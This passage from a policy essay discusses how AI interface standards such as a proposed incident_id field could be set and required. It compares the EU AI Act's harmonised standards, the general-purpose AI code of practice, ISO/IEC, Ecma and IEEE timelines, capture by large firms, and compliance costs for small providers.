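4. A company that follows the standard then enjoys a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A company may use another method, but it then has to show that its method satisfies the law, which can cost more and leaves the outcome less certain. Authorities can challenge the presumption that a product meeting the standard complies with the law if they find evidence that it doesn't.

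If a harmonised standard on logging required an `incident_id` field, a recruitment tool that recorded it as specified would be presumed to meet the logging duty in Article 12, but not the Act's separate rules on data quality or human oversight. The tool's maker would still depend on the model's provider to return the identifier. SC 42's logging project, ISO/IEC 24970, would be a natural place to propose the field.

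The European work is well behind schedule. The Commission first asked for standards under the AI Act in May 2023. On 19 October 2026 it announced a reference to EN 18286:2026, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* describes as the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. It is a management standard, not an interface standard.

A law that relies on standards can stall when the committees writing them are late, as has already happened in the EU. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules so that standards could be ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products.

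### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

Providers of foundation models have separate duties under the AI Act. Until a harmonised standard covers these duties, providers may show compliance by relying on a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. A provider that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the Act and prove it another way.

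The code does not define a common message format. It mentions APIs mainly as one way for signatories to give independent evaluators access to their most capable models, including any chains of thought. The Act itself requires each provider to describe its input and output formats to companies that build on its models, but it does not require providers to use the same format.

The code's section on incidents is more relevant to the proposed field. Under it, providers of the riskiest models promise to track serious incidents and to send authorities a first report within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. A shared identifier would help providers collect evidence from deployers in that time, although the code doesn't require one.

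The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles that a provider must assign under Commitment 8 of the Code: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. This would complement `incident_id`, because a logged code is useful only if someone is responsible for investigating it.

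### Whether interface standards need a global body

AI safety institutes are government-backed technical bodies that study the safety of advanced AI. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries in which these institutes could help write standards. It rates each group on legitimacy, expertise and responsiveness, which is how fast the group can write and update a standard.

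| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Most suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten countries and the EU, which signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds, tests |
| The US and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Incident response and recovery plans |
| The members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Interfaces, terminology |

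The paper assigns interface standards to SC 42 because systems can work together across borders only if many countries take part and adopt the same rules. The paper's ratings are judgements, not measurements. Its summary oddly gives "shared methods for interpretability" as an example of an interface standard, though interpretability research is about what happens inside a model and needs no common message format.

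The timing of recent projects counts against the paper's choice:

| Project | Starting point | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Responses, first revision | Launch, January 2026 | Published April 2026 | 14 weeks |
| Ecma's NLIP | Public call for comments, May 2025 | Approved December 2025 | 7 months |
| ITU-T F.748.43 | Registered August 2023 | Approved March 2025 | 19 months |
| EN 18286 | Commission's request, May 2023 | Reference announced October 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
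| IEEE P3394 | Approved as a project, September 2023 | Still a draft | Over 3 years |

The table gives only a rough comparison because the starting points differ. For example, Ecma's time is counted from Ecma International's *Call for participation on NLIP for communication with AI agents standardization* (2025), but the committee had already done some work by then. Ecma International published a second draft two months later, and the approval date of 10 December comes from ServiceNow's *Ecma TC56 NLIP (Natural Language Interaction Protocol)*. Even so, the different starting points can't explain the gap between a few months and three years.

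Speed matters partly because companies adopt interfaces that no formal body has approved. MCP, for example, spread within months because it saved companies work. The paper could not have considered this case because it appeared in September 2024, two months before MCP. Usefulness to developers seems to matter more than a global vote in settling message formats.

Wide participation is more valuable for deciding what a field means than for setting its format. Engineers can quickly agree that `incident_id` is a string of up to 64 characters, but the people affected and their governments should decide whether a wrongly rejected job application counts as an incident and who must be told about it. The paper's second group would suit part of this work, because American and Chinese providers could exchange warnings more easily if both countries used the same definition.

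*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that the institutes' expertise and funding would help standards bodies move faster. The institutes' experts could shorten the debate over definitions, but not a twelve-week ballot. Each country has only one official representative in ISO, so the experts would have to advise that representative.

### Capture by large firms

Formal procedures don't guarantee broad participation. All the supporters the ITU lists for F.748.43 are Chinese, including Baidu, Huawei, three telecoms companies and a research institute of the central bank. According to the 2024 paper, IEEE participants are disproportionately American, and most SC 42 members lack deep expertise in AI and so may depend on industry. The paper suggests that safety institutes could advise these members in the public interest.

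A company can also recruit allies. In 2007 national standards bodies voted on Office Open XML, a document format that Microsoft had designed and Ecma had approved. About twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before its vote. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing help in connection with the vote. The Swedish standards institute annulled the result because one participant had voted more than once. ISO and IEC still approved a revised version in 2008.

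Providers would be more tempted to narrow the definition of an incident than to change the incident identifier field itself. They might prefer to count only cases of proven physical harm, which would keep their incident numbers low while every reply still passed the conformance test. A government that wants to require the field should therefore define "incident" itself and leave the format to engineers.

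Outsiders also need to know who argued for what. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Open Responses does better in one respect, because anyone can read proposed changes as they appear, but it reserves no vote for the people those changes affect.

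### Rules that come too early

When the IEEE approved P3394 in September 2023, developers mostly built on OpenAI's Chat Completions format. OpenAI released a successor to it 18 months later. A law requiring the older format would have made the `messages` field compulsory just as OpenAI was replacing it, and might have left no proper place for tool calls and reasoning items.

Since January 2018, for example, US federal agencies have had to buy and build websites that meet version 2.0 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, which explain how to make sites usable by disabled people. The World Wide Web Consortium published version 2.1 that June, with new criteria for mobile devices, but the federal rule continued to refer to version 2.0.

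Lawmakers could avoid this by referring automatically to the latest version of a standard, but a private committee could then change a company's legal duties without a public vote. With Open Responses, a few engineers might have that power. A safer law would state the function ("every party must be able to link its records of an incident") and have a regulator keep a list of approved versions, which it could update in months. Article 50(2) of the AI Act likewise states a function for marking outputs, but companies have to work out for themselves which techniques will satisfy it.

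An identifier is a fairly safe thing to require early, because investigators will need to match records whatever models look like in five years.

### Small providers and civil society

Small organisations may struggle to afford even a copy of a formal standard. ISO and IEC charge for most of their standards because sales provide part of their income, while Ecma's are free to download. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest justified free access to four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals, because such standards form part of EU law. That reasoning should help small providers that have to comply with a harmonised standard on AI.

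Helping to write a standard is more expensive than reading one. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, but a charity or a firm of ten people usually can't. The EU funds some organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses in standards work. An industry project could also fund such organisations to attend its meetings, and could give Consumer Reports, which is already a member of the AAIF, a vote.

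Compliance also costs a small firm more in proportion to its size. Adding `incident_id` to a reply might take a few days of programming, but staffing a desk to answer every report within two days is a permanent expense. Requiring both from every provider could drive customers towards the largest ones. A legislator could instead require every provider to issue the `incident_id` and keep the records, with free test software to check both, and apply the two-day deadline only to providers whose models could cause the most serious harm.
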